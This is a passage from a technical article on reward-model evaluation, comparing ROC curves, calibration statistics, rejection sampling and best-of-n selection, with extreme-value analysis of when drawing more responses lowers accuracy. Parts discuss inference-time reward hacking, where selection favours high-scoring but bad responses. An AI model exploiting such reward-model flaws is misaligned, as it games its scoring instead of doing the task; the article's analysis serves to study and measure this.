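The true positive rate at a small false positive rate is one point near the left edge of the ROC curve. The evaluator sets the threshold t so that, say, 1% of bad responses pass, P(S₋ > t) = 0.01, then reports the share of good responses that pass, T = P(S₊ > t). For normal scores, t = μ₋ + 2.326σ₋. In model B, t is 2.713, which is 2.14 standard deviations above the mean score of good responses, so 1.6% of good responses pass.

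| Bad responses passing | Good passing, model A | Good passing, model B | Good passing, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.4% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 26.8% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.06% | 10.3% |

Three reward models with the same accuracy differ here by a factor of 14 at the 1% threshold and by a factor of about 180 at 0.1%. Model B is the best of the three at lenient thresholds, and its curve crosses model A's at a false positive rate of about 29%. It would be a good choice for throwing out the worst half of a policy's responses, but best-of-n with a large n depends on performance at strict thresholds.

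At the 0.1% threshold model B passes a smaller share of good responses than of bad ones, which puts its curve below the diagonal. Hughes (2020), in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, gives the crossing point for normal scores:

F = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋)/(σ₊ − σ₋)).

Model B's ROC curve crosses the diagonal at a false positive rate of Φ(−2.73), or 0.32%. At any stricter threshold, selecting by score is worse than selecting at random. Model C's curve also crosses the diagonal, but at a false positive rate of 99.7%, where a threshold would remove almost nothing.

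Statisticians call such a dip below the diagonal a hook, and a hook that comes from a fitted formula may not be real. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, cites an observation that normal curves fitted to reliable datasets show no hooks, which suggests that the true curves have none either. That observation concerns diagnostic images, and reward models may behave differently. Still, an evaluator shouldn't infer a hook from two means and two standard deviations, but needs to count the responses above the threshold.

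Estimating a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. If 16 of a prompt's 32 responses are bad, the smallest measurable rate above zero is 1 in 16, or 6%. At a threshold that 0.1% of bad responses exceed, an evaluator needs about 10,000 bad responses to expect ten above it, and the estimated rate still has a relative error of about 30%. Dorner and colleagues sampled and scored 1,000 responses to each question to estimate its ROC curve.

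A partial AUC uses somewhat more of the sample than the true positive rate at a single threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve between F = 0 and a small limit α, and dividing it by α gives the average true positive rate over that range. Medical statisticians proposed it because some thresholds have no clinical use. It still ignores everything beyond α, so α has to fit the intended use.

### Log loss, Brier score and calibration error

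The remaining statistics treat scores as predictions of probabilities. For a pair, the prediction is the Bradley–Terry probability p = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) that the first response is the better one. Let y be 1 if the first response really is better and 0 otherwise. Then

log loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

The log loss is the training loss measured on test pairs. Guessing 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. Both statistics are strictly proper, which means that only predicting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. A few confident mistakes can dominate the log loss, because a pair whose rejected response scores ten points above the preferred one adds about 10 to the total before averaging, while no pair can add more than 1 to the total for the Brier score.

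Calibration error isolates one part of this performance: whether predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time. The usual version, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines it, sorts the N predictions into bins and computes

expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. A predictor that returns the average success rate for every input gets a perfect zero, although it distinguishes nothing. The Brier score avoids this trap but usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because some outcomes remain uncertain.

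If a file of preference pairs always lists the preferred response first, every label y is 1, and a correct prediction of 73% looks like an error of 27 points. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore adds a flipped copy of every pair, with the opposite label.

Models A, B and C have the same values on all of these pairwise statistics because the score difference between a good and a bad response has the same normal distribution in each model, with mean 1 and variance 2. Suppose the first response in a pair scores d points higher than the second. The density of this difference is proportional to exp(−(d − 1)²/4) if the first response is the good one and to exp(−(d + 1)²/4) if the second is. The ratio of the two densities is exp(d), so the true probability that the first response is good is sigmoid(d), as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. All three models have a calibration error of zero, a log loss of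 0.49 and a Brier score of 0.16. Model B is perfectly calibrated on random pairs even though most of its highest-scoring responses are bad when half of all responses are good.

Gehrmann criticizes reward model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for reporting accuracy without calibration. The criticism is fair, but as the example shows, also reporting calibration on random pairs would not necessarily reveal problems in the upper tail of the scores.

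Calibration on single responses is a stricter test, where the prediction is the probability that a response is good given its score. A Bradley–Terry score does not give this probability because its absolute level is arbitrary, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for uses that need one. The standard choice, sigmoid(a + b·s) with fitted constants a and b, is exact for model A but cannot fit model B, where the probability of a good response rises and then falls as the score increases. A plot of predicted against observed frequencies would show the misfit if there were enough high-scoring responses to fill the top bins.

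Some reward models produce scores that don't fit these formulas. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration on RewardBench 2 by converting the scores of four candidates into probabilities, where candidate i has probability exp(rᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) of being the correct one. It leaves out two models trained by quantile regression because their scores can't be interpreted this way, although their accuracy is still well defined.

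Whether calibration helps best-of-n is disputed. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, argue that it does. Their verifier reads all the candidate solutions together before predicting whether each is correct, and it improved best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6% over strong baselines. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which plots ROC and calibration curves for a score it uses in best-of-16, notes that the selection depends only on the order of the scores. Recalibration that preserves this order therefore cannot change which candidate is selected, so the gain reported by Kim and colleagues must come from a better order, which comparing the candidates makes possible. The probabilities themselves matter when their verifier decides when to stop generation, because it stops as soon as a candidate's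 predicted probability passes a fixed threshold.

### Which statistics change when the scores are stretched

Some of these statistics depend only on the order of the scores, as best-of-n does, while others also depend on the sizes of the gaps, as reinforcement learning does. The table shows what happens to each statistic when all of model A's scores are doubled, which leaves every ranking unchanged. The last column covers transformations that preserve the order but stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

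| Statistic | Model A | Model A, scores doubled | Can uneven stretching change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | no |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 9.2% | 9.2% | no |
| Overlap | 61.7% | 61.7% | no |
| Standardized gap | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Mean gap | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Log loss on pairs | 0.49 | 0.57 | yes |
| Brier score on pairs | 0.16 | 0.17 | yes |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0 | 0.10 | yes |

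Stretching the score scale does not change the AUC, the ROC curve, or the likelihood ratio of any particular response. The likelihood ratio stays the same because stretching the scale near the response's score changes the densities of preferred and rejected scores by the same factor, which cancels.

The standardized gap does not change when every score is doubled, but it can change under other transformations that preserve the ranking of responses. For example, replacing each of model A's scores s with exp(s) lowers the gap from 1 to 0.64. The standardized gap is therefore a reliable guide to best-of-n only if the scores are roughly normal. The margin test in RewardBench 2's Ties section responds to these transformations in the same way, because it compares one score gap with another.

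A change in scale can also look like a change in quality. Doubling Model A's scores worsens its log loss but does not affect best-of-n, and a larger KL penalty coefficient would cancel the effect on reinforcement learning. Before comparing reward models by log loss, an evaluator can fit one scale factor for each model on separate data, so that the comparison does not depend on arbitrary units. A single factor cannot correct scores whose scale varies across prompts. Reinforcement learning on such scores would optimize reward more strongly on the prompts with the larger scale.

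## How selecting among sampled responses uses the distributions

A developer who knows the score distributions S₊ and S₋ for a prompt can calculate how often selection will return a good response. The calculation needs one more number, the share π of the policy's responses to that prompt that are good. (In the training objective of the first section, π stood for the policy itself.)

### Rejection sampling

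In rejection sampling, the developer fixes a threshold, draws responses one at a time and returns the first that scores above it. A random response is good and passes with probability Tπ, and it is bad and passes with probability F(1 − π), where T and F are the true and false positive rates at the threshold. The returned response is good as often as passing responses are good in general:

accuracy = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

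Each draw ends the search with probability Tπ + F(1 − π), so the average number of draws is

cost = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

In this example, 20% of the policy's responses are good, and the threshold for each reward model lets 1% of bad responses pass. With model A from the previous section, 9.2% of good responses pass. Sampling until one response passes then takes 38 responses on average, and the returned response is good 70% of the time. With model B, only 1.6% of good responses pass, so sampling takes 89 responses on average and the returned response is good 29% of the time.

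The odds that the returned response is good are π/(1 − π) multiplied by T/F, so accuracy rises with T/F, the slope of the line from the origin to the point (F, T) on the ROC curve. A slightly stricter threshold raises T/F exactly when this line is steeper than the curve's tangent at that point. This is true for model A at the 1% threshold, so a slightly stricter threshold would raise its accuracy. For model B, the line is less steep than the tangent, and a slightly stricter threshold would lower accuracy while requiring more sampled responses. Model B's best threshold lets through about 11% of bad responses and yields an accuracy of 40% with seven sampled responses. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, accuracy never falls as the threshold becomes stricter and more responses are sampled.

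As the threshold rises, F goes to zero. If T goes to zero with it, T/F approaches T′(0), the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, and

limiting accuracy = T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π).

With a slope of 10 and π = 20%, accuracy approaches 71% but can't exceed it, however many responses are sampled. Reaching 95% would take a slope of 76. Model A's slope grows without bound towards the origin, so its accuracy approaches 100%, while model B's slope and accuracy both fall to zero. If some good responses but no bad ones pass a threshold, rejection sampling reaches 100% accuracy with a finite amount of compute.

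A judge with only a few possible marks reaches its limit sooner. If it gives its top mark to 30% of good responses and 3% of bad ones, T/F cannot exceed 10 on that prompt unless a lower threshold does better. Accepting only the top mark gives 71% accuracy and requires sampling 12 responses on average. Randomly rejecting some top-marked responses would increase the number sampled without improving accuracy.

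Rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the number of draws varies. When searches average 16 draws, about 4% take more than 50. A developer can cap the number of draws, but some searches then return nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the success rate under a cap as the uncapped accuracy times the chance that at least one response passes. If searches average 16 draws without a cap, that chance is 80% with a cap of 25, so an accuracy of 61% drops to 49% if an empty result counts as a failure.

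Setting the threshold is also difficult. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so a threshold that passes one response in ten on one prompt may pass none on another. The developer would have to set the threshold separately for each prompt, for instance from a first batch of responses. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it needs no threshold.

### Best-of-n as an average over score quantiles

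Let u be the quantile of a response's score, meaning the share of the policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. For a randomly drawn response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A response at quantile u wins a best-of-n selection if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Writing Q(u) for the mean true reward of responses at quantile u, the expected true reward of the selected response is

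V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The reward model affects V(n) only through the curve Q. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier form of this identity. They rescaled the scores to be uniform between 0 and 1 and wrote the true reward of best-of-n as an average over a Beta(n, 1) distribution, whose density is n uⁿ⁻¹. Gui and colleagues credit them for the identity and use it to examine the shape of V.

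When each response is either good or bad, Q(u) is the probability that a response with a score at quantile u is good. Let π be the fraction of responses that are good, and let L be the likelihood ratio at that score, which equals the slope of the ROC curve there. Then Q = πL / (πL + 1 − π), so if the ROC curve is concave, Q never falls as u increases.

Gui and colleagues also give a formula for the value of one more response:

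V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

A new response changes the selection only if it beats the best of the first n. For any quantile u, the earlier best lies below u with probability uⁿ, and the new response lies above u with probability 1 − u. When both happen, the selection moves from below u to above it, so any rise or fall in Q at u contributes to the resulting change in Q. The product uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of a 65th response depends mostly on how Q changes around the 98th or 99th percentile.

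A simple Q shows how this works. Suppose that 20% of responses in the lower half of the scores are good, 80% of those between the median and the 99th percentile, and none in the top 1%. The best of n responses falls in the lower half with probability 0.5ⁿ and below the 99th percentile with probability 0.99ⁿ, so

V(n) = 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) = 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
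|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected response is good | 49.2% | 63.4% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 68.1% | 42.0% | 6.1% |

Best-of-64 is worse than picking a single response at random. If the highest-scoring 1% of responses were as good as those scoring just below them, best-of-64 would return a good response 80% of the time.

The peak is at n = 6 because every later response loses more than it gains. Going from n to n + 1 responses gains 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ from crossing the median and loses 0.008 × 0.99ⁿ from crossing the 99th percentile. The sixth response gains 0.94 percentage points and loses 0.76, while the seventh gains 0.47 and loses 0.75. Each further response halves the gain but shrinks the loss by only 1%, so the loss stays larger.

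### How often the best-of-n curve can turn

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the best-of-n curve, V, has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, neither does V. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another response no longer helps. The proof resembles Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes.

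The reverse does not hold. A best-of-n curve can rise throughout even when Q does not, because averaging over quantiles can smooth out a turn in Q.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem: for any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point. That cannot be right in general. Suppose that the share of good responses is 20% below the median, 80% from there to the 90th percentile, zero from there to the 99.9th, and 100% above it. Then

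V(n) = 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This rises to 51% at n = 3, falls to 5% around n = 42, and rises to 63% at n = 1,000. Q and V both have two turning points here, as the theorem of Gui and colleagues allows.

The difference matters for HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n. It uses a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards to solve for the n at which the slope of V is zero. In this example, the slope is zero near the peak at 3 and again near the low point at 42, and neither is the best n if the developer can sample thousands of responses. When Q has a single peak, the method finds the right n. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a rule that picks among the n responses at random, favouring higher scores to an adjustable degree. They used 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the scores so that, within the top 5%, higher scores went with lower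 true reward. When well tuned, the rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50.

An evaluator can estimate V from a finite pool without drawing new responses. In a pool of K responses ranked by score, best-of-n selects the top-ranked one whenever it is among the n drawn, which has probability n/K. With 32 responses and n = 16, the top-ranked response has a weight of 50% and the second-ranked one 26%. Gui and colleagues show that each change of direction in a curve computed this way requires one in the average true reward by rank. But sampling noise can cause both changes, so an evaluator still needs a confidence interval to judge whether a dip is real.

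The identity also holds for averages over prompts, with Q averaged the same way. But averaging can add turning points. If Q peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones, the average may have two peaks even though each prompt has one, and a single n chosen from the average curve may suit neither group.

### The two methods at equal cost

Rejection sampling also averages Q over quantiles, but with different weights. When it draws n responses on average, its threshold accepts the top 1/n of the policy's responses by score, and the returned response is equally likely to come from anywhere in that top 1/n. Best-of-16 returns a response from the bottom 15/16 of the score distribution 36% of the time, whereas rejection sampling that draws 16 responses on average never does.

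Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n when both draw the same number of responses on average. The best-of-n density n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, while rejection sampling has density n on the top 1/n and zero elsewhere. Of all densities that never exceed n, the rejection sampling density puts the most weight at the top, which is the best choice when Q never decreases.

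For best-of-n with good and bad responses, Dorner and colleagues express accuracy through the ROC curve directly:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − π) n ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

The subtracted term is the probability that a bad response is selected. Each of the n responses is bad with probability 1 − π, and a bad response is selected if all the others score below it. ψ(F) is the probability that any given one of the others scores below it. With a perfect score, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ, the probability that at least one response is good.

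For n = 2, the gain over a single response is π(1 − π)(2 × AUC − 1). This gain depends on the score distributions only through the AUC, so the three example models, which have the same AUC, must tie. The table gives their accuracy when 20% of the policy's responses are good.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Best-of-2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
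| Rejection sampling, average cost 2 | 31.7% | 33.1% | 30.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 55.6% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Rejection sampling, average cost 16 | 61.1% | 38.4% | 82.3% |

The guarantee covers only model A, whose ROC curve is concave. With model B, whose curve is not, the two methods tie at an average of 16 samples per returned response. In the earlier example with no good responses in the top 1%, rejection sampling does better than best-of-n with few samples and worse with many. At an average of 2 samples, it returns a good response 78% of the time, more than best-of-n achieves at any n. At an average of 64, it does so 29% of the time, against 42% for best-of-64, because 64% of the responses it accepts come from the faulty top 1%.

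The advantage of rejection sampling disappears as compute grows without limit. Both methods then put all their weight on the highest quantiles, so both approach the value of Q at the top. Dorner and colleagues prove that this common limit is the one already given for rejection sampling, provided that the ROC curve is smooth near the origin.

They tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder ones. Qwen3 and Llama models both wrote and judged the answers. The judge reasoned about each answer, then rated its chance of being correct from 0 to 10. For most results, the score was the average of five such ratings. For a few GSM8K questions, they compared the accuracy predicted from each measured ROC curve with the accuracy of simulated selections. They single out one case for its visible relative error, a Llama-3.2-3B policy judged by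 a single rating, but the absolute error there stayed below one percentage point. This confirms the formulas but is a mild test of prediction, because the simulations resampled the same 1,000 answers used to measure the ROC curves.

The tests on the full datasets are more informative, because the theorems apply to single prompts and might not have held for averages. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B as the judge, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of answers, and the difference disappeared at larger budgets. This held even though the team capped rejection sampling at 25 answers per question and counted an empty result as wrong.

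### Why small budgets do not reveal large ones

Model B looks like the best of the three reward models when rejection sampling draws an average of two responses for each one it accepts, but it is clearly the worst when the average is 16. At an average of two, the result depends on how well the scores separate the top half of responses from the bottom half, while at high averages it depends on the region of the ROC curve near the origin. Performance in one region is a poor predictor of performance in the other.

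Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at low compute does not determine accuracy at higher compute. Suppose a developer knows the exact accuracy of rejection sampling at every amount of compute up to some limit, and accuracy at that limit is above zero. If the threshold can still be made stricter, these results are consistent with one reward model under which accuracy then falls to 0% and another under which it rises to 100%. For best-of-n, the two reward models match the observed curve to within any chosen tolerance instead of exactly.

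The construction changes only the very highest scores. Gui and colleagues calculate that if two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of responses, their best-of-n accuracy differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If they differ only in the top 0.01%, the gap is at most one percentage point at n = 100. At n = 100,000, the selected response almost always comes from the part that differs, and the gap can approach 100 points. Results from 32 responses per prompt therefore can't show that best-of-1,000 is safe, even if the curve rises steadily up to 32.

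If the ROC curve is assumed to be concave, accuracy cannot fall as the budget grows, so the last observed value is a lower bound on accuracy at larger budgets. The assumption gives no upper bound if accuracy is still rising at the end of the observed range, because the data are then compatible with both an immediate plateau and an eventual rise to perfect accuracy.

The experiments show a milder version of this. On GSM8K question 58, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, different judges gave almost the same best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, the 4B and 32B judges were equally good at small budgets but differed noticeably at larger ones.

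These theorems concern what is possible, but a developer may still forecast well by making assumptions about the score distributions. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits a model based on such assumptions to a pilot set, typically with 8 to 64 labelled responses per task. It then chooses how many responses to draw, which policies to draw them from, and how much of the budget to use for checking them. On seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and software engineering, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation known in hindsight. Choosing well only requires ranking the options, so an error shared by all of them does no harm. But when the system submitted the highest-scoring response, SPLIT was no better than simple curve fitting at forecasting accuracy far beyond the pilot, because that case depends on the extreme top of the score distribution.

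### What the policy has to supply

Selection can return a good response only if the policy produces one, so the accuracy of best-of-n can't exceed the chance that at least one of n responses is good. Researchers call this chance coverage, and it equals 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ when each response is good with probability π. Iyengar reports that on a set of MATH problems, coverage with the policy Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98%, while the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stays near 43%, so on many problems the policy produces a correct answer that this method doesn't select.

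Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, connect the policy's coverage to the ROC curve. They use the word in a second sense, for how far selection may move away from the policy. For each response, they take the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before, average this ratio over the selected responses, and require the average to stay below a limit c. Under this limit, even a perfect judge can raise the share of good responses from π to at most

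π + √(π(1 − π)(c − 1)), or to 100% once c reaches 1/π.

With π = 20%, a limit of 2 permits 60% good responses and a limit of 5 permits 100%. With π = 1%, reaching 100% requires a limit of 100. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is the share of responses that selection has to replace, which is 60% − 20% = 40% for π = 20% and a limit of 2.

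An imperfect judge achieves only part of the improvement. For rejection sampling with c above 1/π, Mukherjee and colleagues find a shortfall from the best permitted policy of

(1 − π) × (1 − π(T − F) / (Tπ + F(1 − π))).

The difference T − F is Youden's index, the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. The expression equals one minus the rejection sampling accuracy derived above, so the two accounts give the same result in this range. They differ when c is small. Rejection sampling makes every passing response more likely by a factor equal to the average number of responses it draws per accepted one, so it exceeds the limit whenever that number is greater than c. Mukherjee and colleagues propose variants that sometimes accept a failing response to stay within the limit.

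They distinguish three ranges of c. In the lowest range, loosening the limit increases the shortfall, because the best permitted policy improves faster than selection with an imperfect judge does. In the middle range, the shortfall may shrink if the judge is accurate enough. In the highest range, loosening the limit makes no difference. In their analyses and experiments, methods based on rejection sampling were better suited to tight limits and best-of-n to loose ones. Dorner and colleagues' result favouring rejection sampling compares the methods under a different condition, with average compute fixed and no such limit.

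### Independence assumptions

The formulas for rejection sampling and best-of-n assume that the policy draws its responses to a prompt independently from one fixed distribution. This assumption fails if the policy revises its earlier attempts or is told not to repeat them. The responses after the first then have their own π and score distributions.

The formulas also assume that a response's score does not depend on the other candidates, so they don't apply to Kim and colleagues' verifier, which reads all the candidates together. Best-of-n also needs a rule for ties. Dorner and colleagues show that breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy as adding tiny random noise to coarse scores, which amounts to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines.

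Neither method requires independence across prompts, but both require calculating the result for each prompt before averaging. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on MATH problems. If every problem had this solve rate, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Calculating coverage from each problem's measured rate and then averaging gives 61%, because the policy almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Using an average π or a pooled ROC curve in the formulas causes the same kind of error.

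Repeated judgements of one response are not independent either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. A majority vote among judges changes both T and F, and raises the limiting accuracy of rejection sampling only if it raises T/F. When most judges accept the same wrong answers, the vote can increase F by a larger factor than T, which lowers the limit. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA's science questions.

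## Why the upper tails decide when many responses are drawn

In the running example, a second response helps all three reward models equally, but by n = 16 model C is far ahead of model B. Yano and colleagues explain such differences by separating the n responses into correct and incorrect ones. If a share π of the policy's responses is correct, about nπ of the n are correct and n(1 − π) incorrect. Let M₊ be the highest score among the correct responses and M₋ the highest among the incorrect ones. Best-of-n returns a correct response exactly when M₊ > M₋, so its accuracy depends on how these two maxima grow with n.

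The number of correct responses varies from one set of n to the next. Yano and colleagues prove that this variation hardly matters for large n, provided selection accuracy doesn't change abruptly when the set contains a few more or fewer correct responses.

### How the highest of many draws grows

The highest of m independent draws is at most x only if every draw is, so

P(M ≤ x) = F(x)ᵐ,

where F(x) is the probability that a single draw is at most x. Extreme value theory studies this expression for large m. Its basic problem, as *Weak Convergence (IA). Sequences of Random Vectors* (2016) sets it out, is to find a shift and a scale that make the distribution of the maximum settle down as m grows.

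If scores are exponential, with F(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, the probability that the maximum of m draws is at most ln m + z is (1 − e⁻ᶻ/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−e⁻ᶻ) as m increases. The maximum therefore grows like ln m, while its spread stays about the same. With a power-law tail, P(S > x) = x^(−α), the maximum grows much faster, like m^(1/α), and its spread grows with it.

After shifting and scaling, the only three possible limiting shapes are Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull (*The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) is a short introduction). According to *Extremes and Records* (2019), power-law tails lead to the Fréchet shape, unbounded tails that fall faster than any power lead to Gumbel, and scores with an upper limit lead to Weibull.

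| Score distribution | Average highest of 100 | Average highest of 10,000 | Limiting shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | Weibull |
| Standard normal | 2.5 | 3.9 | Gumbel |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | Gumbel |
| Power law with α = 3 | 6.3 | 29 | Fréchet |

For normal scores, the chance of exceeding the mean by z standard deviations falls roughly like exp(−z²/2). The highest of m draws lies near the point that about one draw is expected to exceed, where m · exp(−z²/2) = 1. Solving for z gives

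M ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln m).

The scatter of M around this value shrinks in proportion to σ/√(2 ln m).

### The first step and the limit

If both kinds of response have normal scores, subtracting one maximum from the other gives, for large n,

M₊ − M₋ ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋) + (σ₊ − σ₋)√(2 ln n).

As more responses are drawn, the gap between the means stays fixed while the effect of the difference in spread keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually has the higher maximum, whatever the means are. When the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean eventually has the higher maximum, because the scatter of both maxima shrinks towards zero and only the gap between the means remains.

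Yano and colleagues prove a general version for all three limiting shapes. As n grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the correct responses have the dominant upper tail and 0% if the incorrect ones do. In the "critical" case, the two tails match closely enough that accuracy converges to a value in between.

The first step, from n = 1 to n = 2, depends instead on pairwise accuracy. The formula in the previous section gives a gain exactly when this accuracy is above 50%. Combining the direction of this step with the limit gives four patterns.

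| Pattern | First step | Limit | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | up | 100% | μ₊ > μ₋ and σ₊ ≥ σ₋ |
| Delayed gain | down | 100% | μ₊ < μ₋ and σ₊ > σ₋ |
| Gain, then decline | up | 0% | μ₊ > μ₋ and σ₊ < σ₋ |
| Steady decline | down | 0% | μ₊ < μ₋ and σ₊ ≤ σ₋ |

Models A and C belong in the first row and model B in the third. Swapping the labels in model B gives an example of delayed gain. Now 80% of the responses are correct, but their scores have the lower mean and the wider spread, and pairwise accuracy is 24%. Best-of-n accuracy falls from 80% to 61% at n = 12, returns to 80% around n = 500 and then keeps rising.

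When scores are normally distributed, these are the only possible patterns. The likelihood ratio of two normal distributions changes direction at most once, so by the theorem of Gui and colleagues in the previous section, the best-of-n curve also changes direction at most once. Other distributions allow more turns, as in the earlier example with a peak at n = 3 and a low point at n = 42. For these distributions, the first step and the limit don't determine the shape of the curve in between.

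### Where the decline begins

In the third pattern, M₊ leads at first and M₋ catches up later. Setting the approximate difference between them to zero gives √(2 ln n) = (μ₊ − μ₋)/(σ₋ − σ₊), and solving for n gives the crossover point of Yano and colleagues:

n* = exp( (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (2(σ₋ − σ₊)²) ).

For model B, the gap between the means is 1 and the difference between the spreads is 0.366, so n* = exp(3.73) ≈ 42. Model A has equal spreads, so it has no crossover. The formula also gives 42 for model C, because squaring removes the sign of σ₋ − σ₊. But model C's correct responses have the higher mean and the wider spread, so their lead only grows as more responses are drawn. An evaluator has to check which spread is wider before using n*.

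The next table gives best-of-n accuracy for the three models when 20% of the policy's responses are good, calculated from the full distributions rather than the approximation.

| n | 1 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 28% | 56% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| Model B | 20% | 28% | 38% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| Model C | 20% | 28% | 70% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

Model B peaks at about 39% near n = 12 and falls to 35% by n = 42. From around n = 500, it does worse than a single random response. So n* gives the order of magnitude of the best n but not its exact value. Yano and colleagues describe it as a leading-order crossover scale, not the exact optimum, although it agreed well with the observed optimum in their simulations with normal scores.

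The difference arises partly because accuracy starts to fall before M₋ has caught up. In model B, the probability that a response is good peaks at a score of 1.89, the 93rd percentile of this policy's scores. An additional response matters most when it scores near the quantile n/(n + 1). This quantile reaches the 93rd percentile when n is about 14, close to the true peak in accuracy.

The approximation √(2 ln m) is also too large at practical sample sizes. For 42 draws it gives 2.73 standard deviations, while the true average is 2.18. With exact averages and half of the responses correct, M₋ doesn't reach M₊ until n is about 380. The formula for n* also leaves out π. Yano and colleagues give an equation that includes it, but report that using it changed accuracy very little. For model B with π = 20%, that equation has no solution, because incorrect responses outnumber correct ones four to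 one and their highest score is higher on average from the start.

Estimating n* from data is even harder, because the formula for n* squares the difference between the spreads inside an exponential. Halving the difference in model B raises n* from 42 to about 3 million. With 16 correct and 16 incorrect responses, each measured spread has a standard error of about 18%. Increasing the difference between the spreads by one standard error then gives an n* of 4, while decreasing it by one gives more than 10¹⁸. Thirty-two responses to a prompt may suggest that the incorrect scores spread more widely, but they are too few to show where the decline occurs.

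### How slowly an imperfect selector improves

A perfect selector fails with probability (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls roughly like exp(−nπ). With π = 20%, the failure rate is 2.8% at n = 16 and less than one in a million at n = 64.

With normal scores and σ₊ > σ₋, the failure rate falls only as a power of n. Yano and colleagues calculate the exponent as (σ₊/σ₋)² − 1, apart from factors that change more slowly than any power. The extreme value approximation alone gives a slightly different exponent, 2(σ₊/σ₋ − 1), because the maximum of normal draws approaches its limiting shape slowly. For model C, the two exponents are 1.13 and 0.92. Going from 64 to 256 responses cuts its failure rate from 7% to about 1%, which is a large gain but far smaller than a perfect selector's.

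When the spreads are equal, the exponent is zero and only the slower factors remain. Model A still fails 20% of the time at n = 256 and 14% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method, proving that the failure rate in this case falls more slowly than any power of n.

Scores with a fixed maximum, such as a judge's probability that an answer is correct, behave similarly. If both correct and incorrect responses can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, the result depends on which kind is more concentrated there. For example, if the share of correct responses within a distance ε of the maximum is proportional to ε, and the share of incorrect ones to ε², the highest-scoring correct response is typically about 1/n from the maximum and the highest-scoring incorrect one about 1/√n. The failure rate then falls roughly like 1/n.

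### Errors as added noise

The contest between maxima describes what happens to the scores without saying where the two tails come from. Gui and colleagues start instead from a model of the reward model's mistakes. The score is the true reward plus an error,

S = R + ε,

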